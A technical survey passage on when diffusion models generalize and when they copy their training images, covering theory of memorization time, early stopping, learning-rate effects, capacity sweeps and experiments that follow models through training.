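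Two factors make this slow. The noisy training data form n separate clouds, one around each example, and each cloud has 1/n of the total weight. A scorelet lives in a single cloud, so the force that drives the network to learn it is proportional to 1/n. The other factor comes from its shape. The constant part of the kernel, κ(0), spreads every correction equally over the whole cloud, and the corrections on the scorelet's positive side cancel those on its negative side. Only the change in the kernel across a distance of about σ remains, and this change is proportional to σ^ν. The average eigenvalue for a scorelet is therefore proportional to σ^ν/n, which gives

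τ_mem ≳ n/σ^ν

This is a lower bound, because the slowest part of a scorelet takes at least as long as the time estimated from the average eigenvalue. In numerical tests with one-hidden-layer networks, Favero and colleagues found the predicted scaling with n and σ, even when the initialization let the networks' features change during training.

The population score has no factor of 1/n. The eigenvalues that matter for it are determined by the data distribution and converge to fixed values as the dataset grows, so τ_gen again does not depend on n.

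The exponent ν is 1 for the tangent kernel of a ReLU network, which describes the network when all its layers train, and 2 for random features. At σ = 0.01, the factor 1/σ^ν is 100 for the ReLU network and 10,000 for random features. Two networks with the same number of parameters and the same data can therefore start to memorize at very different times. Here the architecture changes the training time needed for copying, so a delay in copying does not by itself distinguish early stopping from architecture as the explanation. The weighting of the loss also affects when memorization starts. Bonnaire and colleagues' formula contains 1/σ² too, but the factor comes from the low weight their loss gives to low noise levels.

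### Overfitting long before copying

Both calculations cover training but not sampling, so they leave open whether a network that has started to fit individual examples also generates them. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analyzed training and sampling together for kernels in high dimensions, where n and d grow in proportion. They allow any data distribution that is neither too spread out nor concentrated near a low-dimensional surface, and they train a separate model at each noise level.

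The argument relies on two unrelated noisy images being almost at right angles in high-dimensional space. With d = 3,072 values per image, their overlap is typically about 1/√d, or 2%, and the kernel is practically linear for such pairs. Only noisy versions of the same training image overlap strongly, and there the nonlinear part of the kernel can add an offset specific to that image. The trained network is thus a linear map plus local bumps, one around each of the n training images.

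The linear map learns the covariance of the data in a time of order d, starting with the directions in which the data vary most. The bumps take a time of order n, which at σ = 0.1, for data with variance 1, is about 100(n/c + d), where c measures how far the kernel departs from a straight line. A more strongly nonlinear kernel has a larger c and overfits sooner, so here too the timing depends on the kind of network.

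As the bumps grow, the linear map loses what it had learned about the covariance. The network receives x = e^(−t)y + σε, where y is a training image, and has to output −ε. The map −x/σ returns −ε with an error of −e^(−t)y/σ. This error is the same for every noisy version of y, so the bump around y can cancel it, and the training loss goes to zero. A new image has no bump around it, so the network uses only the map −x/σ, which corresponds to the score of pure noise.

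Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues divide training into three phases. The losses in the table are per pixel value, for σ = 0.1 and data with variance 1 in every direction. A network that always outputs zero would have a loss of 1.

| Training time | Training loss | Test loss | Generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of order d | Falling | Lowest, about 0.99 at best | New, with roughly the right covariance |
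| Higher powers of d | Close to 0 | About 99 | New, with the wrong covariance |
| Longer than any power of d | 0 | About 198 | Copies |

The test loss doubles in the last phase because the network subtracts a training image unrelated to the new one. The two errors are of equal size and almost at right angles, so their squares add. The increase in test loss depends on the noise level. When noise makes up 90% of the variance, the test loss in the overfitted phase is 0.11, compared with a best possible value of 0.10.

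The samples contain no copies during the middle phase because the sampler never gets close to a bump. It starts from random noise, and its overlap with every training image stays around 1/√d until the noise reaches its small final level. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times up to roughly d^(7/6), which includes the start of overfitting, and expect it to hold for the rest of the phase. This low overlap may also explain why George and colleagues found copying when they started the sampler from noised training images, which is where the bumps act.

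In these solvable models, the time proportional to n is therefore when overfitting starts, not copying. In the kernel theory, copying comes later than any power of d, and for d = 3,072 even d³ is 29 billion. Real networks copy sooner, and in Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Nets the copying time was also proportional to n. None of these theories derives that proportionality, so the evidence for it is experimental. The theories do explain why a network takes longer to fit single examples in a larger dataset, which it must do before it can copy them.

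### The Gaussian limit and the shape of the data

The kernel theory also predicts low-quality samples. Because the sampler uses only the linear part of the network, its output follows a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The covariance depends on the training images and the stopping time, but all other structure in the data is lost. This is true for any stopping time, even though the network could represent any function. Samples from a Gaussian with the covariance of photographs have the typical colours and smoothness of photographs, but they contain no faces or objects.

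More data would not help much within this theory. In ordinary regression, a kernel of this type learns quadratic functions only when n is about d². For CIFAR-10 images that means about 9 million examples, and the dataset has 50,000. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect a similar pattern for generation but have not proved it. The random-features calculation also does not show how a network learns non-Gaussian structure, because its true distribution is Gaussian. Early stopping can thus explain why a model does not copy its training data, but not, by itself, why its images look real. According to Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, that requires features that change during training, an architecture with structure such as locality or attention, or data with few true dimensions.

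Images fit the last of these conditions, and theorists often model them as points near a curved surface, or manifold. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a network learns the position of this surface first and the individual examples much later. In its experiments, the learned score quickly aligns with the direction towards the nearest point on the surface, long before copying starts, and stays aligned as training continues.

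A rough score is enough to bring samples onto the surface. Suppose that a sample is at distance r from it, and that the network has learned the pull towards the surface with a strength c, where c = 1 is correct. The score across the surface is then −cr/σ². The standard deterministic sampler changes r at the rate dr/dσ = cr/σ, which gives

r ∝ σ^c

If the noise falls from 1 to 0.01, the distance shrinks by a factor of 100 when c = 1 and by a factor of 10 when c = 0.5. As σ goes to zero, r goes to zero for any positive c. *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, in which the sampler ends on the surface even with large steps and a large relative error in the score.

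This is a plausible reason why models produce realistic images well before they have an accurate score. It explains less about novelty, because a model that copies its training images is also producing images on the surface. Reaching the surface also doesn't guarantee the right distribution along it, so a model could produce only realistic images and still produce some kinds far too often. The proof in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* also assumes an accurate score at moderate and high noise. How a network learns that score from limited data remains a question about its architecture.

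### What early stopping prevents

Early stopping has long been used in ordinary regression because the training labels contain random errors. A network learns the broad pattern first and the errors later, so stopping in time keeps it from learning the errors. Denoising seems to fit this description, since the network's target is noise.

The comparison with label noise does not fit, because in high dimensions the noisy image almost completely determines the target. For images with 3,072 values of variance 1 and noise of σ = 0.1, the weight of a wrong training image in the memorizing denoiser is around e^(−300,000). Given the training set, one can therefore identify which image a noisy input came from and exactly which noise was added. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that the remaining uncertainty is exponentially small in a power of the dimension d. The network is learning from labels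 without errors, but the function it is learning is the empirical score. Favero and colleagues also distinguish the gap between the empirical and population scores, which is structured and covers every possible input, from random errors in a set of labels.

Farghly and colleagues calculate what early stopping does prevent, in a very wide version of their linear network. Along a direction that is missing from the training set, full training makes the score far too steep, with a slope of −100 instead of −0.99 at σ = 0.1. If training stops at time τ, the slope is

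−(1 − e^(−2σ⁴τ))/σ²

At σ = 0.1, it passes the correct value at τ ≈ 50 and reaches −2 at τ = 100 and −86 at τ = 10,000. Farghly and colleagues prove that stopping at a time of order 1/σ² keeps the test loss bounded as the noise goes to zero, whereas the fully trained network's loss grows without limit.

In this calculation, the best stopping time depends on the noise level, rising from about 0.35 at σ = 1 to 50 at σ = 0.1 and 5,000 at σ = 0.01. A network shared across noise levels stops training on all of them at once, so it will overfit some and undertrain others, although sharing reduces this problem. Even stopping each level at its own best time may not give the best overall result. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared several schedules of stopping times on Gaussian data and found that, when the sampler also stopped slightly early, a schedule with a worse test loss produced a distribution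 slightly closer to the true one.

### Steps too large to settle

*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) shows that a large learning rate can permanently keep a two-layer ReLU network from reaching the empirical score on one-dimensional data.

Close to a minimum, the loss looks like a parabola in each direction. If its curvature is λ and the step size is η, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. When λ is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step jumps across the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. Training can therefore settle only in minima with a curvature of at most 2/η. (Wu and colleagues scale the step with the width of the network, which changes the constants but not the argument.)

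The empirical score sits in a very sharp minimum because its slope changes a lot between neighbouring training points. Wu and colleagues prove that any network with a training loss near the minimum must have a slope that varies by an amount of order 1/σ², where σ is the noise level. At a stable minimum, the slope can vary by only about 1/(2η), where η is the step size. Both conditions can hold only if η is small compared with σ². With larger steps, training cannot settle arbitrarily close to the empirical score, however long it lasts.

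The exact threshold for η is 4,096σ²/(a n² g), where g is the smallest gap between two training points and a is the factor e^(−t) by which the noising process shrinks the data. For n random points on an interval, g is proportional to 1/n², so n cancels out of the threshold. Unlike the memorization time, this protection does not clearly improve with more data, and Wu and colleagues leave the role of n as an open question.

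The theorem gives only a weak guarantee. Its proof requires σ to be below about an eighth of the smallest gap between training points, which is about 0.0006 for 20 random points on an interval of length 2. The distance it guarantees from the empirical score is also tiny. If the weights are allowed to be as large as an exact copy of that score requires, the guaranteed excess training loss is proportional to σ²⁰, which is far too small to show that copying stops.

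Wu and colleagues' experiments show a stronger effect. They trained a network on 10 points in two dimensions, using more passes through the data at smaller learning rates to make the runs comparable. At a learning rate of 0.05, the samples clustered around the training points. At a learning rate of 2, they spread out and resembled a Gaussian fitted to those points. A network whose slope can't vary computes a linear score, and a linear score produces Gaussian samples. Very large steps therefore lead to the same loss of structure as in the kernel theory. Wu and colleagues do not claim that a larger learning rate improves sample quality.

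In practice, a high learning rate gives only partial protection against copying. Bonnaire and colleagues kept the learning rate of their U-Nets fixed at 0.01, and the networks still copied when the dataset was small and training was long. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, to improve the final samples, weakens the protection because training can then settle at higher curvature.

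## Experiments that vary network size and dataset size

Experiments supported the capacity explanation before there was a theory for it. Researchers usually train networks of several sizes on datasets of several sizes, each for a long but fixed time, and count the copies of training images among the images that the final models generate. Yoon and colleagues, who proposed the explanation in a 2023 workshop paper, also suggested that a single model can copy some classes of images and generalize on others.

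### The largest dataset that a network copies

Gu and colleagues quantified the capacity hypothesis by defining "effective model memorization" as the largest number of training examples at which, on average, at least 90% of generated images are copies by the one-third distance test. They estimated it by training a network on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size and interpolating to the size at which the memorization fraction crossed 90%. These runs lasted 40,000 epochs (passes through the dataset), ten times the usual length.

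A U-Net with a base width of 128 channels produced 92% copies when n was 1,000, 61% when n was 2,000 and about 10% when n was 5,000. The share of copies falls gradually as n grows, with the 90% mark near the start of the decline and the capacity threshold n*(p) at the end. The table gives the 90% mark for several networks and image sizes. The figure of 35 million parameters is scaled from the 320-channel network, since the parameter count grows with the square of the width.

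| Network | Parameters | Image size | Largest n with 90% copies | Pixel values in that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 channels | 35 million | 32 × 32 | about 1,000 | 3 million |
| 128 channels | 35 million | 16 × 16 | just over 4,000 | 3 million |
| 128 channels | 35 million | 8 × 8 | about 8,000 | 1.5 million |
| 320 channels | 219 million | 32 × 32 | about 5,000 | 15 million |
| 128 channels, 12 blocks per resolution instead of 2 | 138 million | 32 × 32 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 3 to 6 million |

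Some of these results look like the effect of a capacity limit. When the images were shrunk from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 pixels, each had a quarter as many values, and the network copied four times as many images. Widening the network from 128 to 320 channels gave it about six times as many parameters, and it copied a training set five times as large. In all these cases the network had 11 to 14 parameters for every pixel value in the set.

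The pattern does not hold for depth, since the 90% mark rose as Gu and colleagues went from two to six blocks per resolution, then fell as they added more. A deeper network can compute anything that a shallower one can, because the extra blocks can pass their input through unchanged. The fall must therefore come from training. Gu and colleagues also report that still deeper networks may fail to train.

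Training settings also changed the amount of copying in networks of a fixed size. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero at each step, had little effect on the 1,000-image runs at strengths up to 0.01. At 0.05 the memorization fraction dropped from 92% to 14%, and at 0.1 it was 1%. A U-Net variant called NCSN++, which differs in details such as how it encodes the noise level, produced about 45% copies from 1,000 images, compared with over 90% for the standard network. These results are consistent with Gu and colleagues' definition, which depends on the training procedure as well as the network and the data. It is based on the datasets a network does copy under a given procedure, which can be far fewer than those it could copy.

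Another of their experiments casts doubt on their hypothesis that the default network, with about 56 million parameters, lacks the capacity for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They gave every training image its own label and fed the label to the network along with the noisy image. Within 12,000 epochs, more than 65% of the generated images were copies. The network without labels produced none in the same number of epochs. The labels require an extra embedding layer, so the two networks differ in size, but most of the network is unchanged. A network of roughly this size can evidently store a large part of CIFAR-10 well enough for the images it generates to count as copies, even though the dataset has almost three pixel values per parameter.

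The result does not show that the network could represent the empirical score without labels. When label i belongs to a single image, the exact solution is D(x; σ, i) = yᵢ, so the network can look up the image by its label and ignore the noisy input. Without labels, it must also work out which of the 50,000 images the input came from. The network can therefore store the images, but without labels it might still lack the capacity to identify the source image, or might not be trained long enough to learn how.

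### Different networks, same starting noise

Counting copies shows when a model memorizes, but not what it has learned when it doesn't. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, therefore compared models with each other. They started two models from the same random noise and ran a sampler that adds no further randomness. They counted the two outputs as a match if the copy-detection network SSCD gave them a similarity above 0.6. The reproducibility score is the share of 10,000 starting noises that produced a match. The generalizability score is the share of generated images with no match in the training set.

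Zhang and colleagues trained networks of several capacities on CIFAR-10 subsets of several sizes. Different models produced matching images from the same noise when the dataset was small and again when it was large, but much less so in between. With small datasets, the images matched because all the models were copying training data. Their outputs matched those of the memorizing denoiser started from the same noise, and their training loss fell to its theoretical minimum. With large datasets, the models produced matching images that were not in the training set. The dataset size at which this happened depended on the network's capacity. Following Yoon and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues described the large-data regime as one where the network cannot memorize the whole dataset.

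Agreement between models held across convolutional and transformer networks and across training procedures. It rarely occurred in other families of image generators, such as generative adversarial networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models trained on enough data learn the true distribution. But the models they compared were trained on the same images, which could also explain the agreement.

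### Two networks with no training images in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, ruled out that possibility by training the two networks on different images. They shrank the photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to 80 × 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and drew two subsets with no image in common. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each subset for 1,000 epochs, then generated an image from each network starting with the same noise. They repeated this for subsets of 1 to 100,000 images.

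| Images in each subset | Compared with the other network's output | Compared with the network's own training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Different | Nearly identical to one of them |
| 1,000 | Different | Similar to one of them, with distortions in some regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical | No close resemblance |

Trained on 100,000 images each, the two networks turned the same noise into almost the same new face. Their error on training images also matched their error on held-out images at every noise level.

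This test is harder to pass than a search for copies. A model that recombined pieces of its training images would produce no exact copies, but two such models trained on different images would produce different pictures. Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw this kind of recombination in networks trained on 100 photographs of bedrooms, whose samples were patchworks of training images. The test shows that the variance term in the bias-variance split is close to zero, meaning that the learned score hardly depends on which images were in the training set.

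Kadkhodaie and colleagues obtained the same result with 80 × 80 bedroom photographs. They also obtained it with smaller images and a plainer convolutional network of only 700,000 parameters. Two of these networks agreed after each was trained on 20,000 bedroom images at 32 × 32 pixels. However, for some starting noises, the two face networks trained on 100,000 images each produced different faces, with their paths separating about halfway through sampling.

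Low variance does not guarantee that the learned distribution is right, since two networks could learn the same wrong distribution. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) links part of the similarity between networks to the mean and covariance of the data. Over much of the noise range, a trained network's score is close to the score of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data. Two random sets of 100,000 faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so networks trained on them can have similar scores in that range without learning much about faces. This can't explain all of the similarity, because samples from such a Gaussian contain no recognizable faces.

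The test also does not show why the networks did not copy. Kadkhodaie and colleagues credit the network's inductive biases, which they connect to harmonic patterns that follow the contours of each image. The result would also fit a capacity limit, since a set of 100,000 images has 640 million pixels, or 84 for every parameter. The networks may also have trained too little. Each of these networks took about 195,000 steps, but that is only 1,000 epochs, and Gu and colleagues' longest runs had 40 times as many. The networks also do not receive the noise level as an input, and omitting it has the same effect as a ridge penalty in Farghly and colleagues' linear calculation.

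Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained U-Nets on images of four sizes, from 20 × 20 to 160 × 160 pixels, and enlarged the network along with the image, from 360,000 to 31 million parameters. Every network therefore had about 1,000 parameters per pixel of a single image. Larger images needed more training examples to close the gap between training and held-out error, though the increase was much smaller from 80 × 80 to 160 × 160 than from 40 × 40 to 80 × 80. The ratio of parameters to pixels in the dataset does not explain this result, because a threshold set by that ratio would be at about the same n for every image size.

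### Sweeps over network width

Two 2026 studies varied the width of a U-Net over a much larger range and trained for much longer. Farghly and colleagues trained networks with base widths from 2 to 128 channels on the first 1,000 images of CIFAR-10, so the widest network had roughly 4,000 times as many parameters as the narrowest. They ran each one for a million steps and kept the checkpoint with the lowest training loss. The narrowest networks generated poor images, those of intermediate width generated good new ones, and the widest came close to copying the training set. As width increased, the test error fell and then rose.

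The networks of intermediate width are good evidence for a capacity limit, because a million steps is a long time to train on a dataset of this size. Gu and colleagues' 128-channel network copied training images 92% of the time after only about 78,000 steps on 1,000 images. However, when Farghly and colleagues chose the stopping time by test error, that error no longer grew with width, so the extra parameters did harm only late in training.

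Urfin and colleagues varied network size over an even wider range, from about 29,000 to 240 million parameters, using 32 × 32 grayscale CelebA faces. They used training sets of 512 to 8,192 images, each with a fixed number of noise draws, and ran every experiment for 2 million steps at a constant learning rate. At the end of training, the test loss on 2,048 images showed the double descent that their theory predicts.

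When they instead took each network at the step where its own test loss was lowest, the loss fell steadily as network size increased across the whole range. A large network stopped at that point beat every small network trained to the end. The largest networks generalized best, provided that training stopped in time, which goes against a simple reading of Yoon and colleagues' hypothesis, in which a network generalizes because it is small.

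The FID of the early-stopped networks improved with size, worsened starting at a width of 16 channels (1.8 million parameters), and then improved again. Urfin and colleagues found that the 16-channel network's test loss reached a minimum and rose again, while its FID kept improving until the last step. They conjecture that FID would no longer worsen at intermediate sizes if they stopped each network at its best FID. That rule would be risky in general, because FID barely changes when a network copies its training images, but this network's memorization fraction stayed below 0.1% for all 2 million steps. The network clearly overfit without memorizing. This does not show that 1.8 million parameters are too few to copy 2,048 faces, because a network trained on only eight noise draws per image can overfit those draws instead of learning the empirical score.

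### Too small or not finished

All these experiments stop after a finite number of steps, so a network that has not copied its training data by then may be too small to do so, or it may need longer training. In the smallest networks in Urfin and colleagues' sweep, the test loss was lowest at the end of training. These networks may still have been improving after 2 million steps, so we cannot tell from their results what longer training would have done.

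A study's training budget also affects the threshold it finds. If τ_mem is proportional to n, a sweep over n with a fixed number of steps would find a threshold even if the network had unlimited capacity, because training on the larger datasets would end before copying began. Gu and colleagues and Kadkhodaie and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of epochs, so doubling the dataset doubles the number of steps. Copying should then start at about the same epoch for every n.

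Gu and colleagues still found far less copying at 5,000 images than at 1,000. A capacity limit could explain the difference, but so could copying that spreads more slowly in larger datasets. In Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 networks, copying began after about the same number of epochs for datasets of 2,048 to 16,384 images, but the memorization fraction then rose more slowly for the larger ones. Whether a network reaches Gu and colleagues' 90% mark depends on both when copying starts and how fast it spreads, so at a fixed number of epochs the memorization fraction would fall as n grows even without a hard capacity limit.

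Comparisons between network sizes are also hard to interpret because size affects how fast a network learns. Marion and Wu trained networks of 3 to 201 million parameters and found that the larger ones started copying sooner. After a fixed number of steps, a large network may therefore have copied its data while a small one would need more steps to do so, which looks the same as a capacity threshold.

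In the random-features model, with a fixed dataset and very low noise, network size affects τ_mem only through the factor 1/(1 − √(n/p))². All the networks in this table have more features than training examples, so they would all approach the empirical score if trained indefinitely.

| Features per training example, p/n | Time to overfit, relative to an infinitely wide network |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 |
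| 16 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 130 |

If training were limited to ten times the memorization time of a very wide network, the networks with p/n of 2 and 1.2 would appear unable to overfit. The experiment would then overestimate the capacity threshold in p by more than a factor of two. The distortion is greatest near the threshold because very wide networks all memorize at nearly the same speed.

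Urfin and colleagues' U-Nets behaved similarly. In the wider networks, the test loss fell and then began to rise at almost the same step regardless of width. This matches the top of the table but conflicts with the steady speed-up that Marion and Wu found. The narrowest networks showed no rise within 2 million steps. Across the whole sweep, the peak in test loss appeared only after enough training, and it moved to narrower networks as training continued. Urfin and colleagues describe width and training time as "two substitutable axes" of the same effect. The apparent size threshold therefore depends partly on the length of the run, and a longer run would move it towards smaller networks.

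## Experiments that follow models through training

A network that ends up copying its training data may have generated good new images earlier in the same run. To find out, researchers generate thousands of images at intervals during training and measure their quality and the share that are copies. They can then directly measure τ_gen, the time when samples first become good, and τ_mem, the time when copies start to appear.

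### Two times in one run

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces from CelebA, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to grayscale. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. Each step used 512 images, or the whole training set if it was smaller, and every run lasted at least 2 million steps. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images, used FID to compare them with held-out faces, and counted copies with the one-third distance test.

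In a network with 4 million parameters, FID reached its lowest value after about 100,000 training steps for every dataset size and then stayed flat. Copies appeared after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images, or about 307,000 steps for 1,024 faces. The network trained on those faces generated no copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% of its images were copies after 1.62 million steps.

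For the largest set, 32,768 faces, the rule implies that copying should begin after about 10 million steps. Bonnaire and colleagues trained the network on that set for 11 million steps, and its test loss stayed close to its training loss, although overfitting normally starts well before copying. The set had about eight pixel values for every network parameter. The delay may grow faster than n once the dataset is large relative to the network, as it does in the random-features model, but one run is not enough to tell.

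Wider networks went through both phases faster. Doubling the base width halved both times, which gives the approximate values in this table.

| Base width | Parameters | Good images after | Copies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 190,000 steps | 600n steps |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 steps | 300n steps |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 steps | 150n steps |

The random-features model does not predict this speed-up, because when the network is large, the number of features cancels out of both the time when images become good and the time when copying starts. The two times shrink together, so their ratio depends only on n, the number of training faces. They coincide at roughly 300 faces for all three widths, and with fewer faces copying starts before the images are good. If capacity were the limit, a network with 16 times as many parameters should be able to copy a much larger dataset.

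Bonnaire and colleagues measured the boundary between copying and novelty at τ_gen, 3τ_gen and 8τ_gen, and found that it rose as training lengthened. The same rules explain this rise. If copying starts after 300n steps, the boundary should lie near 300, 900 and 2,500 faces at these three times.

### Larger networks, text and transformers

Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net of about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. The network has ten parameters for every pixel value in even the largest set, so a capacity limit is unlikely to matter. With 16,384 images, it reached its best FID, 5.4, at about the step where its training and validation losses separated, and none of the images it generated at that point was a copy. FID then rose again, and when training ended at 262,144 steps, 1% of the generated images were copies. On the smaller sets, the share of copies reached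 100%. The same network generalized first and copied later, although Yoon and colleagues had called memorization and generalization mutually exclusive.

The memorization time was again roughly proportional to n. When Favero and colleagues fitted the rule to training sets of up to 2,048 images, it predicted the memorization time for 16,384 images to within 12%. A developer could therefore estimate a safe stopping time for a large dataset from short runs on small subsets, as long as nothing else about the training changes.

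The same delay appeared when training started from an existing model. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on up to 8,192 captioned images. After 8,192 steps, the generated images were about as varied as the dataset. After 262,144 steps, their similarity to the nearest training image had doubled, and some were recognizable replicas.

The text experiment used a model with 165 million parameters that learns to fill in characters hidden by the noising process. It was trained on sets of 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages, each 256 characters long. The memorization time grew in proportion to the number of passages, and afterwards the model reproduced passages with a few wrong letters. This noising process adds no Gaussian noise, so the delay does not depend on Gaussian noise. The sets were far too small to teach a model English, so the experiment is much better evidence of when copying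 starts than of how good the text was before then.

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, compared a diffusion transformer with a GPT-style transformer, which generates an image one pixel at a time, predicting each from the ones before it. Their images have 36 black or white pixels in groups of G, and every group must contain an even number of black pixels. Because they chose this rule, they could check exactly whether a generated image followed it and whether it copied a training image. They defined τ_mem as the training step at which copies reach 10% of the samples and fitted it to 34 runs for each kind of network.

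| Network | Copies after | Steps at n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net with 4 million parameters (Bonnaire and colleagues) | 300n | 1.2 million |
| Diffusion transformer (Wang and colleagues) | 35 n^1.14 | 460,000 |
| GPT-style transformer (Wang and colleagues) | 2.1 n^0.97 | 6,700 |

The exponent of n is close to 1 in every row, so the linear delay is not specific to diffusion models. The factor in front varies enormously, so a stopping time measured on one kind of model is a poor guide to the stopping time for another. Part of the difference between the first two rows may come from the data and the optimizer. But the two transformers were trained on the same data, and the GPT-style one started copying about 70 times sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because it repeatedly receives the same beginnings of sequences, whereas a diffusion model receives each example with fresh noise,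 which slows both learning and copying.

### What a model learns before it copies

A long interval between τ_gen and τ_mem is only useful if the model learns something worthwhile during it. To test this, Favero and colleagues repeated Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment, in which two networks share no training images, but compared the networks throughout training. Each network was trained on 2,048 faces, and both generated images from the same starting noise. The two networks produced nearly identical images until τ_mem, after which the images from each network moved towards its own training set.

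Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared their networks only after training, and the two trained on 1,000 images each generated different faces. The result of Favero and colleagues suggests that these networks may also have agreed earlier in training and then diverged. However, some of the faces that Favero and colleagues' two networks agreed on were incoherent, because 2,048 images were not enough to learn how a whole face fits together.

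To measure such partial learning, Favero and colleagues turned to an artificial grammar. A string in this grammar grows from a single symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces the symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has m equally likely replacements, drawn at random once and then fixed. Rules at the lowest level concern neighbouring symbols, while rules at higher levels connect distant parts of the string. In earlier work on the same grammar, the group had found that learning all rules up to level ℓ takes about

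v m^(ℓ+1)

examples, where v is the number of different symbols, and that the number of training steps required grows in the same proportion.

With 16 symbols, four replacements and three levels, the formula gives 4,096 strings. Favero and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter networks on different numbers of strings from this grammar. Networks trained on 256 or 1,024 strings produced valid strings only by copying. For networks trained on 4,096 or 16,384 strings, fewer than 15% of generated strings contained errors after about 4,096 training steps, well before copying began. More training data lengthened the phase in which networks produced mostly valid strings without copying.

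An experiment on a deeper grammar, with five levels and three replacements, showed what happens in between. The formula gives 144 strings for the first level, 432 for the second, 3,888 for the fourth and 11,664 for the fifth. A network trained on 1,024 strings learned the two lowest levels one after the other. It never learned the two highest, and its output obeyed their rules only once it was copying whole training strings. Two such networks with no training strings in common gave nearly the same outputs until copying began, so they had learned the same incomplete grammar. Stopping early prevented copying here, but no stopping time gave strings that were both new and fully valid.

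Wang and colleagues found that the interval between learning and copying can also disappear when a rule takes too long to learn. In their even-number task, the diffusion transformer learned the rule after about 1,000 steps with groups of two pixels, 10,000 with groups of three and 100,000 with groups of four, while the memorization time hardly changed. With groups of six, the network started copying before it learned the rule if it was trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images, and learned the rule first if it had more. The extra images delayed copying but did not speed up learning. With groups of nine or more, the network never learned the rule within a million steps, and the valid images it generated were copies.

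The new images were only new arrangements of familiar groups of pixels. A group of four pixels has only eight valid patterns, so the training set contains all of them many times. Even with groups of 12, Wang and colleagues found almost no valid groups that the network had not already been trained on.

### Network size, batch size and learning rate

Marion and Wu tested how four of a developer's other choices affect the two times, varying each separately in U-Nets trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. They measured quality by the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the features of generated and real images along many random directions. They recorded the best value reached before the training and test losses separated.

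| Increase in | Overfitting starts | Best quality before it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size (2,048 to 16,384 images) | Later, in proportion to n | Better |
| Network size (3 to 201 million parameters) | Sooner | Better |
| Batch size (16 to 128 images) | Sooner, in inverse proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate (10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴) | Sooner, but less than in proportion | Better |

The effect of network size is hard to reconcile with a simple capacity explanation. If generalization depended on the ratio of parameters to training data, enlarging the network would act like shrinking the dataset. Enlarging it did make copying start earlier, as a smaller dataset does, but it also improved the best images produced before overfitting. This fits Urfin and colleagues' finding that early-stopped large networks generalize best.

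The better quality at high learning rates is broadly consistent with Wu and colleagues' theory, in which large steps keep a network away from the narrow minimum at the empirical score. But that theory is about where training ends, whereas Marion and Wu saw the benefit in the middle of training. In their experiments, the learning rate had little effect once copying had begun.

Marion and Wu expected quality to improve until τ_mem and then get worse. In their runs on 2,048 images, it improved, worsened and improved again, a double descent in training time. The pattern appeared in both FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, with either training or test images as the reference. They conclude that ordinary overfitting is not the cause, since it should make the training and test scores diverge. But those scores also stayed close once the networks were copying, which weakens the argument. Marion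 and Wu also checked whether the network learns some noise levels later than others, which could have caused a temporary dip in quality, but found no clear pattern. The effect remains unexplained. It did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but they point out a similar bump in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curve for 1,024 faces.

This makes FID a poor guide to when to stop training. Stopping when FID first rises may miss better images later in the run, but by the second improvement the model may be copying training images. Comparing the results for training and test images would not reveal the copying.

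### Steps or passes through the data

Most of these experiments kept the batch size fixed while n changed, so doubling n also doubled the number of steps in one pass through the data. A memorization time proportional to n could therefore mean that copying starts after a fixed number of passes, or after a number of steps that grows with n regardless of batch size. In the first case, a batch eight times larger would make copying start after an eighth as many steps, while in the second it would not change the number of steps.

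Bonnaire and colleagues found that when copying starts depends on the number of training steps, not the number of passes through the data. They trained U-Nets on 128 to 512 faces and used the whole dataset at every step, so each step was a full pass. The step at which copying started grew in proportion to the dataset size n, whereas it would have been the same for every dataset if copying took a fixed number of passes. They saw the same proportionality in a small network trained on full batches of eight-dimensional synthetic data, both with SGD and with Adam, the optimizer that most diffusion models use. Favero and colleagues found almost the same memorization time with small and full batches, but they made this comparison in networks with one hidden layer. They trained their U-Nets on CIFAR-10 and CelebA only with batches of 128.

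Marion and Wu found the opposite. When they trained U-Nets with Adam and increased the batch from 16 to 128 images, overfitting started after an eighth as many steps, and so after the same number of passes through the training data. Wang and colleagues also describe memorization in terms of updates per example, but they used batches of 256 throughout, so their results fit either account.

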